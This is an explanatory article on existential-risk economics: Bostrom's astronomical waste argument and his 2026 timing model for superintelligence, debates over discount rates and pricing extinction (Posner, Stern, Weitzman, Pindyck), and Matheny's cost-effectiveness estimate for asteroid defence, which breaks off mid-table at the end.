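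If others already hold the stars, humanity cannot use them, and its delay wastes nothing there. If others would fill the stars soon after humanity's extinction and live equally well, a total utilitarian would count their lives too, so the loss from extinction would be small. Peter accepts that a very high probability of an occupied universe would invalidate Bostrom's conclusion, but he has found no plausible argument for one. The probability would have to be extremely close to certainty, because even with a one-in-a-million chance that the supercluster is free, a century's delay would lose 10³² lives in expectation by Bostrom's main estimate. The amount of delay worth accepting for a given reduction in risk would not change, provided that the chance of finding the stars free stays the same while humanity waits. A rival approaching from a nearby galaxy would increase the loss from waiting.

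### How the phrase changed its meaning

In Bostrom's paper, astronomical waste is the value lost by delaying space colonization. Many later writers have used the phrase for the value lost if colonization never happens, and the EA Forum collects several examples. The researcher Carl Shulman wrote in 2012 of the astronomical waste that would result if an asteroid suddenly wiped out humanity. Siebe Rozendal wrote in 2019 that extinction would be an "astronomical waste". Gwern Branwen linked to Bostrom's paper to support the claim that extinction would lose astronomical amounts of utility. An entry on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, defines the term as the opportunities people miss by not colonizing the universe, which could mean colonizing it late or never.

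The change in meaning is understandable, since Bostrom used the loss from delay mainly to show how much greater the loss from extinction would be. The EA Forum suggests "astronomical stakes" for the value that extinction would destroy, so that "astronomical waste" can keep its original meaning. Bostrom's 10³⁸ is the number of lives lost through one century's delay. If the settled future lasted a billion years, extinction would lose ten million times as many, or 10⁴⁵. Quoting 10³⁸ as the loss from extinction therefore greatly understates it. Bostrom also went on to reject the argument that astronomical waste is a reason to hurry.

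## Speed or safety for people already alive, 2003 to 2026

Bostrom addressed his rule of minimizing existential risk to utilitarians who count everyone who might ever live. In the last part of the same 2003 paper, he asks what a utilitarian with a person-affecting view should do. On this view, people who never come to exist because of delay do not count. Future people who will exist whatever anyone does would count, but Bostrom notes that in practice there are almost none, because any action with a large effect on the future also changes who gets conceived. The people alive today are therefore almost the only ones who count.

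### What the living stand to lose

If nobody now alive will live long enough to use many of the resources beyond Earth, sudden extinction would take an average of 40 years from each of about six billion people, or 240 billion years of life. Bostrom calls this a large disaster, but of roughly the same order as poverty, hunger and disease. On this assumption, reducing existential risk is very important but does not outrank everything else, and what each person should work on depends on where they can do the most good.

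A $24 million project that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million would save 240,000 years of life in expectation, at $100 per year. A donor should prefer this project to a health program that saves a year of life for $500, but not to one that does so for $50. The choice is therefore close, whereas on the total view the project would be far better than either program.

Bostrom then drops the assumption that nobody alive will share in the settlement of space. Medicine might learn to halt and reverse aging, or machine intelligence might speed up all technology within a few decades. Because technology forecasts have such a poor record, he thinks no one should give this less than about a 1 percent chance. If people alive today did get there, they might live for billions of subjective years with greatly expanded minds. To someone who values every year equally, a 1 percent chance of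 a billion years is worth ten million years in expectation, which is 250,000 times the 40 years she would otherwise lose.

The argument does not depend on the 1 percent figure, since even a one-in-a-million chance of living a billion years has an expected value of a thousand years. Valuing every year equally is more doubtful. Bostrom concedes that extra wealth does little for people who already have enough, and that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than many people of modest means. He replies that future technology may find new ways to turn resources into well-being, and that a longer life and a more capable mind may not have the diminishing returns that money does.

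### Why the living cannot simply wait

A total utilitarian can accept a ten-million-year delay in settling space for a single percentage point of safety, because the people who eventually settle it need not be the people alive now. A person-affecting utilitarian wants people alive now to be there, and they would die during such a delay. Bostrom concludes that the person-affecting utilitarian must weigh the risk of people dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone, and should put more emphasis on speed than a total utilitarian would.

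The 2003 paper gives no exchange rate between speed and safety for a person already alive, but death rates provide a rough one. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts deaths at 170,000 a day, which is about 62 million a year, or slightly less than 0.8 percent of the world's population. If sharing in the settled future is worth far more than the rest of an ordinary life, a year's delay reduces what living people can expect by about 0.8 percent. The delay benefits them only if it raises the chance of success by a larger proportion. When that chance is already high, one percentage point of safety justifies a delay of little more than a year.

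### Forty years against 1,400

The 2026 working paper applies this kind of trade-off to superintelligence. The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had called for a global ban on advanced AI, arguing that building it would kill everyone, and other writers had compared developing it to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks it is more like a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease, who will eventually die of the disease if she refuses.

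He considers only people alive today and leaves the impersonal view, which also counts possible future generations, for later work. He also leaves out what he calls arcane considerations, such as aliens, simulated worlds and the moral status of digital minds.

The simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people have an average of about 40 years left, roughly the gap between global life expectancy (73) and the median age (a little over 30). With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07 percent, and a person who faced it every year would live for about 1,400 more years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

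(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97 percent.

The general version replaces the years with yearly risks of death, *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after a successful one. It also weights each year by the quality of life, *q*₀ before and *q*₁ after. Launching now is better than never launching if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) ÷ (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

If life after the launch were also twice as good, the highest acceptable risk would rise to 98.6 percent. The limit is much lower if superintelligence improves medicine without curing aging. If life expectancy rises only from 40 to 60 years, the limit is 33.3 percent, or 66.7 percent if life after the launch is also twice as good.

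### How long to wait for safer systems

A now-or-never choice leaves out the obvious alternative of launching later, when the systems are safer. In Bostrom's timing model, the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed percentage each year as researchers make progress on safety. Meanwhile, people keep dying at the ordinary rate.

The best moment to launch comes from comparing one more year of waiting with launching at once. Let *p* be the current risk, *r* the rate at which it falls, and call the 1,400 years the prize. Waiting costs a person *m*₀ × (1 − *p*) of the prize, because she may die before a launch that would have succeeded. It gains her *r* × *p* of the prize, because the launch becomes safer, and she also lives through the year itself, which is worth *m*₁ of the prize. The two sides are equal when

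*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*)

She should wait until the risk falls to this level, then launch. If risk falls by 10 percent a year, the level is about 19 percent, whatever the starting risk. If risk halves every year, the level is about 3 percent, because waiting reduces the risk so much. If risk falls by only 1 percent a year, she should accept a 69 percent chance that everyone dies.

Bostrom also posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong with tables of the resulting delays. Some of them appear here.

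| Initial risk | Yearly fall in risk | Best delay, no discounting | With 3% discounting | With 3% discounting and later life twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | none |
| 50% | 1% | none | 29.1 years | none |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years |
| 95% | 1% | 31.4 years | 92.9 years | 44.2 years |

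(The posted table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. A commenter found the error, and the paper's own formula confirms the correction.)

Discounting at 3 percent a year reduces the 1,400 years to the equivalent of about 33 and the 40 years to about 18, so the longer life is worth less than twice as much as the shorter one. The now-or-never limit falls from 97 percent to about 44 percent. Discounting therefore favours waiting when the only benefit of superintelligence is a longer life. The effect can reverse if life afterwards is much better, because an impatient person also dislikes postponing the improvement.

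The model overstates the harm of waiting because it gives everyone the same constant risk of death, 2.5 percent a year, to produce an average of 40 more years of life. At that rate about 200 million people would die in the first year, more than three times the 62 million implied by the paper's own daily figure. Most people now alive will die decades from now. With a death rate of 1 percent a year, closer to what they face in the next decade, the wait the formula recommends for the first row of the table rises from eight months to almost nine years.

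### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Nobody can launch a superintelligence today, so the later models divide the wait into two parts. The first lasts until artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the paper does not define precisely, is ready to deploy, and the second is a deliberate pause before deployment. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest at the start of the pause, when researchers can test the real system and use it to help them. In his scenarios, risk falls 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years, then 25 percent a year for one year, then 5 or 10 percent a year for five years, and 2 percent a year after that.

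In one scenario, AGI would be ready in five years, and the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year until then. If the decision-maker could choose the length of both the period before AGI is ready and the pause after it, she would skip the five years and then pause for 1.3 years. If the risk started at 95 percent, she would use all five years and then pause for another four and a half. Bostrom summarizes the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

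The 1.3 years are the combined length of the two fast stages that Bostrom assumes, during which the risk falls by almost half. After that, each further year reduces the risk much less. He has reasons for expecting progress in this order, but he chose the rates for illustration. If researchers learned little from the real system, or if it were dangerous even to study, there would be less reason to hurry towards it.

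He also considers what would change the length of the pause. Waiting would do more harm if partly developed AI made the world more dangerous, for example by spreading biological weapons. It would do much less harm if another route to anti-aging medicine appeared, and he mentions a possible launch 50 years from now in that case. If tests could indicate how dangerous a system is, a policy of launching early after good results and waiting after bad ones would replace a fixed launch date.

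Old, sick and poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch than the young and comfortable, since they have less to lose and cannot wait as long. Giving extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice recommend, therefore favours an earlier launch.

Bostrom adds that the models do not by themselves support any policy. An attempt to pause could come too early and discredit later attempts, or move the work to less careful developers and military programs. A temporary pause could also become permanent.

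### How much rests on the 1,400 years

In the LessWrong discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader objected that the figure of 1,400 years seemed arbitrary, and that a million or a billion would have made immediate launch the model's best choice in all but extreme cases. Bostrom agreed that he had picked the number "somewhat arbitrarily", to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk from AI is high. He replied that in his fuller models, which include discounting and value each extra year less as a life gets longer, immediate launch would not always be best in those cases, even with a billion years.

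The basic formula supports him without either addition. The table shows its results for an initial risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year.

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Highest acceptable risk, now or never | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33% | 10.8 years |
| 200 years | 80% | 2.5 years |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 8 months |
| 1 million years | above 99.9% | 5 months |

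Raising the assumed lifespan from 1,400 years to a million shortens the delay by about three months, while reducing it to 60 lengthens the delay to more than a decade. Beyond a few centuries, the exact lifespan hardly affects the timing, because the person mainly cares whether she gets the long life at all. The result therefore depends much less on the exact number than on whether superintelligence would cure aging soon after it arrives.

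The acceptable risk also depends on who receives the cure. One commenter suggested that perhaps only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires would live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would then rise by about four and a half hours, and almost no risk would be worth taking. If a tenth of humanity received the treatment, the now-or-never limit would be 77 percent. But that limit is based on the average gain, and nine people in ten would be accepting a risk of death for no gain of their own.

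Another reader complained that the paper explores many rates of safety progress but never estimates how likely medicine is to extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that such a breakthrough could justify a much longer wait. He answered that longevity medicine has progressed slowly so far, though AI short of general superintelligence might speed it up. Asked about cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival, he said there is at least some chance that existing methods already work, but very few people use them.

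### What people want besides long lives

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the restriction to people alive today a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom say that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström holds him responsible for choosing which analysis to publish now and which to postpone, since a misaligned superintelligence might arrive before the postponed analysis does. He also thinks that the model misrepresents what people alive today want. He expects that most of them would not accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000, and he himself cares about future generations, a preference that the model leaves out. Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks superintelligence should have the consent of a solid majority of people on Earth, though not necessarily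 of everyone.

The researcher Jan Kulveit similarly complained on LessWrong that in Bostrom's surgery analogy a social planner decides and the patient's wishes have no place. Bostrom replied that an analysis can inform a choice no matter who makes it. He said he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but it may be part of a more plausible mixed view, so it is worth knowing what it recommends. He thinks the wish that the world not end belongs in the impersonal analysis, which he postponed.

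A person alive today who wants humanity to continue is worse off by her own standards if it does not, so her wish could count even on a person-affecting view. The dispute is then about how strong such wishes are. One commenter cited falling birth rates and the survey by Schubert and colleagues as signs that they are weak, although reminding respondents of the long term changed many answers in that survey. Another replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any.

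A modest concern for future generations makes the best delay in the model much longer. One reader reran the basic version assuming that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a 20 percent initial risk falling by 10 percent a year, the best delay rose from eight months to 11 years. People would still expect to live about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19 percent to about 6 percent. The delay grew to at least four years in every case the reader tested.

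### Killing 97 percent for the sake of the rest

A commenter on the same page found a more troubling implication in a footnote, where Bostrom says that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. Consider two launches:

- *The gamble.* There is a 97 percent chance that everyone dies, and otherwise everyone lives for 1,400 years.
- *The sacrifice.* The launch certainly kills 97 percent of people, chosen at random, and the rest live for 1,400 years.

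Life expectancy is 42 years in both cases, so the simple model accepts both. The commenter thinks that almost everyone would find the sacrifice abhorrent. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the gamble is worse than the sacrifice, because the sacrifice leaves survivors who can have descendants.

Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, and that it would be highly misleading to say it shows which risks are acceptable. His fuller models include considerations that this one omits. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected results are identical. People who care about equality may also object to such killing because its outcome is so unequal, although everyone had the same chance of survival beforehand.

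The fuller models lower the acceptable risk, but they do not distinguish between the two launches, because each person faces the same odds of the same outcomes in both. The distinction between killing and letting die has some force against the commenter's argument, but less than in many other cases, because the decision-maker in the model chooses to launch a system that she knows may kill everyone. Equality counts against the sacrifice only because everyone shares the same fate in the gamble, even when that fate is death. All of these replies omit the future that the sacrifice would leave open and the gamble would probably destroy.

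## Discounting the future and the price of extinction, 2004 to 2009

Discounting at 3 percent a year changed the best launch date in Bostrom's timing model. The same rate has a much larger effect over the centuries that matter for extinction. The economists and lawyers who tried to put a price on catastrophe between 2004 and 2009 therefore had to choose a discount rate or find a way to avoid using one.

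### What goes into the rate

Economists usually build the social discount rate, the yearly percentage that public decisions take off later costs and benefits, from a formula that goes back to the British mathematician Frank Ramsey in 1928:

*r* = *δ* + *η* × *g*

Here *δ* is the rate of pure time preference, which discounts well-being only because it comes later. The growth rate of consumption per person is *g*, and *η* measures how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer. When *η* is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income, and when *η* is 2, it is worth a quarter as much. A government that sets *δ* at 1 percent and *η* at 2, and expects growth of 2 percent, gets a discount rate of 5 percent.

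At 5 percent, something 500 years away counts for about one 39-billionth of its present weight (1 ÷ 1.05⁵⁰⁰). A government that applied this rate to lives would save one person today rather than 39 billion people five centuries from now. Parfit used a similar example in his 1983 essay *The Further Future*, where one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 400 years. (At 5 percent it takes about 425 years to reach a billion, and his 1984 book used 500.)

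Economic growth can't justify discounting future lives. The term *η* × *g* reflects the idea that later people will be richer and will benefit less from an extra dollar, but a richer person loses no less by dying. Only *δ* could be a reason within the formula to discount lives.

### Cowen and Parfit against discounting lives

The economist Tyler Cowen and Parfit argued against this use of *δ* in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992). They asked the reader to imagine learning at twenty-one that she will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra wanted an extra helping of dessert. Even at a discount rate of 1 percent a year, one death in Cleopatra's time would have outweighed some 700 million deaths today.

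They take the usual arguments for discounting one at a time and show that each supports something other than giving effects less weight because they come later. Distant effects are less certain, for example, but that is a reason to weight them by their probability. Parfit made this point in 1983 using the example of escaped radiation. A leak in 400 years may kill fewer people than a leak next year because someone may have found a remedy by then. If the deaths will happen anyway, however, their date does not make them matter less. Similarly, people may owe more to their own children than to strangers, but this hardly entitles them to inflict grave harm on strangers.

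The strongest argument for discounting is that money can be invested. Sunstein and Rowell (2007) defend discounting on the ground that it applies to money, not lives. If a government values a life at $8 million and discounts at 10 percent, it should spend only about $580 today to save a life a century from now. The same $580, invested at 10 percent, would grow to $8 million by then and could pay for the rescue. Cowen and Parfit accept that returns on investment matter, but this reasoning works only if someone makes the investment and if money can prevent or repair the harm later, which is impossible after extinction because nobody is left to spend it.

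Cowen (2007) reports that some economists think the problem largely solves itself because people care about their children and grandchildren. That concern covers a few generations, and it may not even protect the youngest people already alive. *“Future generations” are already here* (2012), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, notes that pure time preference gives more weight to the lifetimes of people born earlier, even among people alive at the same time. At 3 percent a year, a daughter born 25 years after her mother would count for less than half as much.

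### Posner's $600 trillion

In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), Posner started from the value of a statistical life, the sum society pays to prevent one expected death. Sunstein's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* explains how to calculate it. If workers receive an extra $600 a year for accepting a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, 10,000 of them together receive $6 million for one expected death.

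Estimates of this kind averaged about $7 million when Posner wrote. He thought this was far too high for very unlikely catastrophes, partly because most people accept tiny risks for negligible benefits, and he lowered it to $50,000. To allow for future generations he doubled the world's population of six billion, in what he called a "crude adjustment". As Stone (2005), in *Anti-Prognostication*, sets out, this gave the price of extinction:

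2 × 6 billion × $50,000 = $600 trillion

Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, found none of Posner's reasons for the lower value remotely persuasive. The amount a person will pay to avoid a risk already falls in proportion to the risk, so Posner's cut reduces the weight of small risks a second time. People also tend to overestimate some small risks, especially unfamiliar or dreaded ones. Parson noted that Posner used the low figure only as a lower bound for his two least likely disasters, and that a normal figure would strengthen his case for more protection.

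Posner compared these prices with current spending. According to a summary by Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, his rule of thumb is that society should spend as much on preventing a disaster as the disaster would cost multiplied by its probability. Dividing actual spending by the cost gives the probability at which that spending would be right. The United States was spending about $3.9 million a year on tracking asteroids, which would be the right amount for a loss of $600 trillion if the yearly chance of extinction were about 1 in 150 million. Asteroids large enough to kill nearly everyone arrive every 50 to 100 million years, so the spending roughly fit the rule.

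Posner got a very different answer for a smaller asteroid that would kill 1.5 billion people and had a yearly probability of 1 in 250,000. Because this risk is larger, he valued each life at $2 million, which put the loss at $3 quadrillion. The expected loss was therefore $12 billion a year, about three thousand times actual spending.

The two prices are hard to reconcile. The cost assigned to killing a quarter of humanity is five times the cost assigned to killing everyone, only because the smaller disaster is more likely. An economist can reasonably spend more on the likelier danger, but should count its probability only once, when multiplying it by the loss.

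Parson also objected to the rule itself, because Posner compared total spending with total expected loss, while the right amount to spend depends on how much each extra dollar reduces the danger. If no telescope or rocket could reduce the risk, the right amount would be zero, and if a cheap measure could remove it, the right amount would be far below $12 billion. The magazine Reason, in *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?*, criticized Posner for leaving out spending that protects people indirectly, such as military action against terrorists who might use biological weapons.

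### The price of a particle collider

Posner also applied his price to the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, which smashes gold nuclei together. Some physicists had considered whether these collisions might create a strangelet, a hypothetical particle that could convert all the matter it touched until the Earth became a dense ball about a hundred meters across.

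Posner put the collider's benefits at $250 million a year for ten years, or $2.1 billion after discounting at 3 percent. Building and running it would cost $1.7 billion, leaving a gain of $400 million. He then assumed a 1 in 10 million chance of extinction each year and valued the loss from extinction at $600 trillion. The expected loss was $60 million a year, or about $500 million over the decade after discounting, which turned the gain into a loss of $100 million. He concluded that the collider should close, at least temporarily.

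Small changes to his figures reverse this result or make it far more extreme. The table shows the effect of changing one figure at a time, using the alternatives Parson discusses.

| Change to Posner's figures | Expected loss from extinction | Net value of the collider |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.5 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| Yearly risk of 1 in 500 million, the upper bound from the European laboratory CERN | $0.01 billion | +$0.4 billion |
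| Yearly risk of 1 in 500,000, the middle bound from Brookhaven | $10 billion | −$10 billion |
| Each life worth $5 million | $51 billion | −$51 billion |
| Benefits of $200 million a year | $0.5 billion | −$0.5 billion |

When a writer for The Harvard Crimson asked Harvard's high-energy physicists about the danger, they unanimously rejected it. This does not quite settle the matter, since Bostrom points out that when an analysis gives a disaster a minute probability, the chance that the analysis contains a hidden mistake may be much greater. But that chance has no market price. Parson doubted that the calculation would make the decision more rational, and thought that people would mostly use it to justify a choice they had already made on other grounds.

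### Survival as the only reason to discount

In *Intertemporal Impartial Welfare Maximization* (2002), a working version of an article he published in 2005, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng argues that impartiality requires people to value the welfare of future generations as highly as their own. But humanity might not survive to enjoy that welfare, so he proposes weighting it by the probability of survival instead of discounting it. If the chance of extinction is *p* each year, welfare *t* years from now should have a weight of (1 − *p*)ᵗ.

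Nicholas Stern, who led the British government's 2006 review of the economics of climate change, used the same idea. He set *δ* at 0.1 percent a year, and the chance of extinction was his only reason for setting it above zero. The chance of surviving a century is then 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 90.5 percent, so his rate is equivalent to a 9.5 percent chance of extinction per century.

An annual extinction risk of 0.1 percent cannot describe most of humanity's history, since a species facing it for 300,000 years would have had almost no chance of surviving. It makes more sense for the present, because Bostrom expects most of the risk to come from new technologies. If the risk stayed at that level indefinitely, humanity could expect to last only about another thousand years. If it fell to 0.001 percent a year after one century, humanity could expect to last about 90,000 years.

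With *η* at 1 and growth of 1.3 percent, Stern's full discount rate was 1.4 percent. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, objected that this was far below the return people get on their investments. He argued that if other investments pay more, a government that cuts emissions to earn Stern's rate leaves future people poorer than if it had invested the money elsewhere. His own model had *δ* at 1.5 percent and *η* at 2, for a rate of about 5.5 percent. A million dollars of climate damage a century away counts as about $250,000 today at Stern's rate and about $4,700 at Nordhaus's.

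Another economist, Partha Dasgupta, showed that in a simple model where savings earn 4 percent a year, people who applied Stern's values to everything would have to save 97.5 percent of their income. Posner similarly worried that treating all future lives equally would reduce the present generation to bare subsistence. Cowen and Parfit's answer to such worries is to limit directly how much one generation should sacrifice, since a discount rate would also permit people to cause distant deaths for trivial benefits.

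In this debate, extinction appears only as a reason to care less about climate damage. Stern treated the 0.1 percent annual risk of extinction as fixed and did not ask what lowering it would be worth. Ng (2011), in *Consumption tradeoff vs. catastrophes avoidance*, complained that the dispute over the discount rate had neglected this question. Ng (2016), in *The importance of global extinction in climate change policy*, argues that the danger of extinction may justify strong action even if consumption is discounted at about 5 percent.

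Ng compares extinction risk to the risk of a house fire. The more likely a fire is, the less sense it makes to spend money on decorating and the more sense it makes to clear the brush around the house. Yet he also found that a higher risk of extinction can make people less willing to pay to reduce it. If the yearly risk is normally a constant 0.1 percent, cutting it by 0.01 percentage points for a single year adds a tenth of a year to expected survival. If the usual risk is 1 percent, the same cut adds only a hundredth of a year, because the expected future is shorter.

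### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman thought that Stern and his critics were arguing about the wrong part of the formula. *Structural Uncertainty and the Value of Statistical Life* (Weitzman 2007), the working paper behind his 2009 article, begins with how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Averaged over eighteen studies, the chance of more than about 6°C was 5 percent, and Weitzman assumed a 2 percent chance of more than 8°C. The Earth has not been that warm for at least tens of millions of years. Many economists ignored these probabilities because they were so speculative, but Weitzman set out to prove that they carry more weight for that reason.

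His proof concerns how much people today would give up to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in the future. That depends on how poor future people might be, because the value of an extra unit rises as consumption falls. With *η* at 2, each halving of consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable. To get the answer, an economist multiplies the value of the extra unit in each possible future by that future's probability and adds up the results.

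If she knows how widely growth varies, and it follows a bell curve, the sum is finite. Very bad outcomes become improbable faster than an extra unit becomes valuable. The Ramsey formula then gains one small term:

*r* = *δ* + *η* × *g* − ½ × *η*² × *s*²

where *s* is the typical variation in growth. With *η* at 2 and *s* at 2 percent, the rate falls by only 0.08 percentage points.

In reality she has to estimate *s* from limited evidence, which includes very few rare disasters. She must therefore average over many possible values of *s*, including large ones. This gives the distribution a "fat tail", meaning that probabilities fall much more slowly as outcomes become more extreme. The table shows an invented example with *η* at 2. In the thin-tailed case the probabilities follow a bell curve, and in the fat-tailed case they fall with the fourth power of the number of halvings. Both cases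 give a single halving a weight of one.

| Number of times consumption halves | Value of an extra unit | Value × weight, thin tail | Value × weight, fat tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 3.6 | 1 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 0.006 | 1.6 |
| 10 | about 1 million | almost 0 | 105 |
| 20 | about 1.1 trillion | almost 0 | 6.9 million |

With the fat tail, the products eventually grow without limit, and so does the sum. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem. No finite amount of evidence removes the problem, and a higher *δ* doesn't either, because it multiplies an infinite sum by a smaller number.

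To get a usable answer, the economist has to stop adding somewhere. In the example, stopping after 10 halvings gives a total of about 180, and stopping after 20 gives about 10 million. Ten halvings leave each person with a thousandth of today's consumption, which nobody could survive on. Where she stops therefore depends on how bad she thinks the end of civilization would be. Weitzman represented this judgment with a number similar to the value of a statistical life. His number measures how much consumption people would give up to reduce the risk of losing civilization or the natural world. The expected loss grows without limit as this number rises, and he presumed only that the number was very big.

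### Replies from Nordhaus and Pindyck

According to a discussion on the economics site Econlib, Nordhaus replied that the theorem implies the world would pay $10 trillion to remove a 1 in 100 billion chance of an asteroid strike. That values whatever the asteroid would destroy at 10²⁴ dollars, more than ten billion years of world output. At Posner's price of $600 trillion, removing the same risk would be worth $6,000.

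The example shows that nobody acts as if the loss were unlimited. Weitzman did not recommend doing so, and he imposed a limit himself. But he had no way to measure where that limit lies, and the gap between $6,000 and $10 trillion shows how much depends on its position. Nordhaus also questioned how general the result is, because it needs both a fat enough tail and a formula in which an extra unit of consumption becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero.

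The economist Robert Pindyck developed this second point in a 2011 article, *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*. He argued that if economists cap the value of an extra unit of consumption, a thin-tailed distribution can justify as much spending as a fat-tailed one, or more. Strong action against climate change may still be worthwhile if bad outcomes are likely and harmful enough, whatever the shape of the extreme tail.

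### Several catastrophes at once

Nordhaus had also pointed out that climate change is one of several low-probability dangers to civilization. Ian Martin and Pindyck (2015) showed that a government cannot value them one at a time. The American Economic Association's *Does cost-benefit analysis apply to catastrophic events?* (2015) explains that ordinary cost-benefit analysis assumes a project is too small to affect the whole economy. But averting a global catastrophe makes everyone safer, and people who feel safer will pay less to remove the next danger. Each project also leaves less money for the others.

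Suppose society would give up 20 percent of its consumption forever to avert either of two identical catastrophes if it could avert only one. With *η* at 2, Martin and Pindyck's formula implies that it would give up about 33 percent, not 40, to avert both. If averting each costs 18 percent, society should avert only one, even though each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own.

In Martin and Pindyck's example, society would pay to avert each of seven catastrophes in isolation, but it should avert only five. It should not avert the most damaging one, climate change that permanently reduces output by 20 percent, because they assumed it was relatively unlikely. They stressed that their figures were rough guesses. The result counts against studying risks separately and adding up the findings, although it may be impossible to list every possible catastrophe.

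### Pricing the absence of people

The value of a statistical life is based on what people accept for risks to themselves, so multiplying it by the world's population prices only the deaths of people now alive. On that count, the second step in Parfit's comparison, from 99 percent of people dead to everyone dead, is tiny compared with the first. Posner's doubling of the figure for extinction makes the second step slightly larger. Measured in lives, the first step is then 5.94 billion and the second 6.06 billion, a margin that depends entirely on the choice of two as the multiplier.

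Posner knew that much larger multipliers were possible. He cited the physicist Adrian Kent's estimate that 100 quadrillion people might live before the Sun destroys the Earth. Even if each life were valued at $50,000, the collider's 1 in 10 million risk would cost $500 trillion a year, several times the world's output.

Weitzman, Martin and Pindyck measured losses in terms of consumption. With *η* above 1, their formula makes a life with almost no consumption almost infinitely bad, but extinction leaves nobody living such a life. Valuing the loss from extinction requires comparing a future with people to one without them, and the return on capital does not help with that comparison. Ng's method can make it, because it counts the welfare of everyone who might live, but it treats extinction as a large loss only on the total view or something close to it.

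Governments still discount at rates that make distant centuries almost irrelevant. In 2025 the United States withdrew guidance that had lowered its standard rate to 2 percent and returned to its 2003 rates of 3 and 7 percent. At 3 percent, a benefit 500 years away counts for about one 2.6-millionth as much as the same benefit today. Economists who study extinction now often avoid the problem by counting only people alive today. Charles Jones did so in 2025 when he estimated how much to spend on reducing the risk from AI, and Bostrom did so in his 2026 model.

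## Matheny's cost-effectiveness estimate, 2007

The health economist Jason Matheny used cost-effectiveness analysis, which does not require a price for the end of civilization, as Posner's and Weitzman's approaches did. It divides a project's cost by the years of life the project saves, so the project can be compared with a vaccine or a new drug. This shows which project saves years of life at the lowest cost, but not how much to spend in total.

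*Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (Matheny, 2007) applied cost-effectiveness analysis to human extinction, using asteroid impacts as the example. In an article for the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with dangers to humanity, Matheny suggested why other analysts had avoided the subject. Extinction may seem impossible, inevitable, beyond anyone's control or trivial beside other social problems. The methodological and philosophical difficulties may also seem too great. Asteroids are a good test case because large ones have certainly hit the Earth and people can do something about them.

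### How much life extinction would destroy

The estimate needs a figure for how long humanity would otherwise last, and Matheny took it from the record of human species. *Homo erectus*, an extinct relative, survived for more than 1.6 million years. If it lasted about 1.8 million years and *Homo sapiens* has already used up 200,000 years of a similar span, 1.6 million remain. Typical mammal species last one to two million years, so the figure is not unusual. With a constant population of ten billion, extinction would destroy

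10 billion × 1.6 million = 1.6 × 10¹⁶ years of life

If each life lasts a hundred years, that is 160 trillion lives, about a third of Sagan's total. The fossil record of related species is a weak guide to how long humans will survive, because nuclear weapons could shorten that time and vaccines could lengthen it.

Every future year has the same weight in Matheny's calculation, as Cowen and Parfit had argued it should. The calculation includes the chance that humanity dies out sooner only in its estimate of how long humanity will last.

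### The asteroid defence

Matheny's example is a system that would find dangerous asteroids over the next century and deflect any on course to hit the Earth. Asteroids about ten kilometres wide strike roughly once in 100 million years, so the chance of a strike in any given century is roughly one in a million.

| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Years of life that extinction would destroy | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ |
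| Chance of an extinction-level impact in a century | 1 in 1 million |
| Share of that risk the system removes | half |
| Expected years of life saved | 8 billion |
| Cost of the system | $20 billion |
| Cost per year of life saved | $2.50 |

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, report Matheny's $2.50 but give a different cost for the system, $1 billion. With the other inputs unchanged, that cost would give about 12 cents.

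The assumption that the system removes half the risk is less well supported than the frequency of impacts. *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* (2016), by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, adopts Matheny's 50 percent but notes that existing technology may be unable to deflect asteroids large enough to cause extinction. If the system removed only 5 percent of the risk, the cost would be $25 per year of life, which is still very low.

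### How long the future has to be

The estimate depends much more on the length of the future. With Matheny's other inputs fixed, the cost per year of life is $4 million divided by the number of years humanity is expected to last. At Stern's extinction rate of 0.1 percent a year, the expected future shortens to about 1,000 years and the cost rises to $4,000.

| Future that counts | Cost per year of life |
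|---|---|
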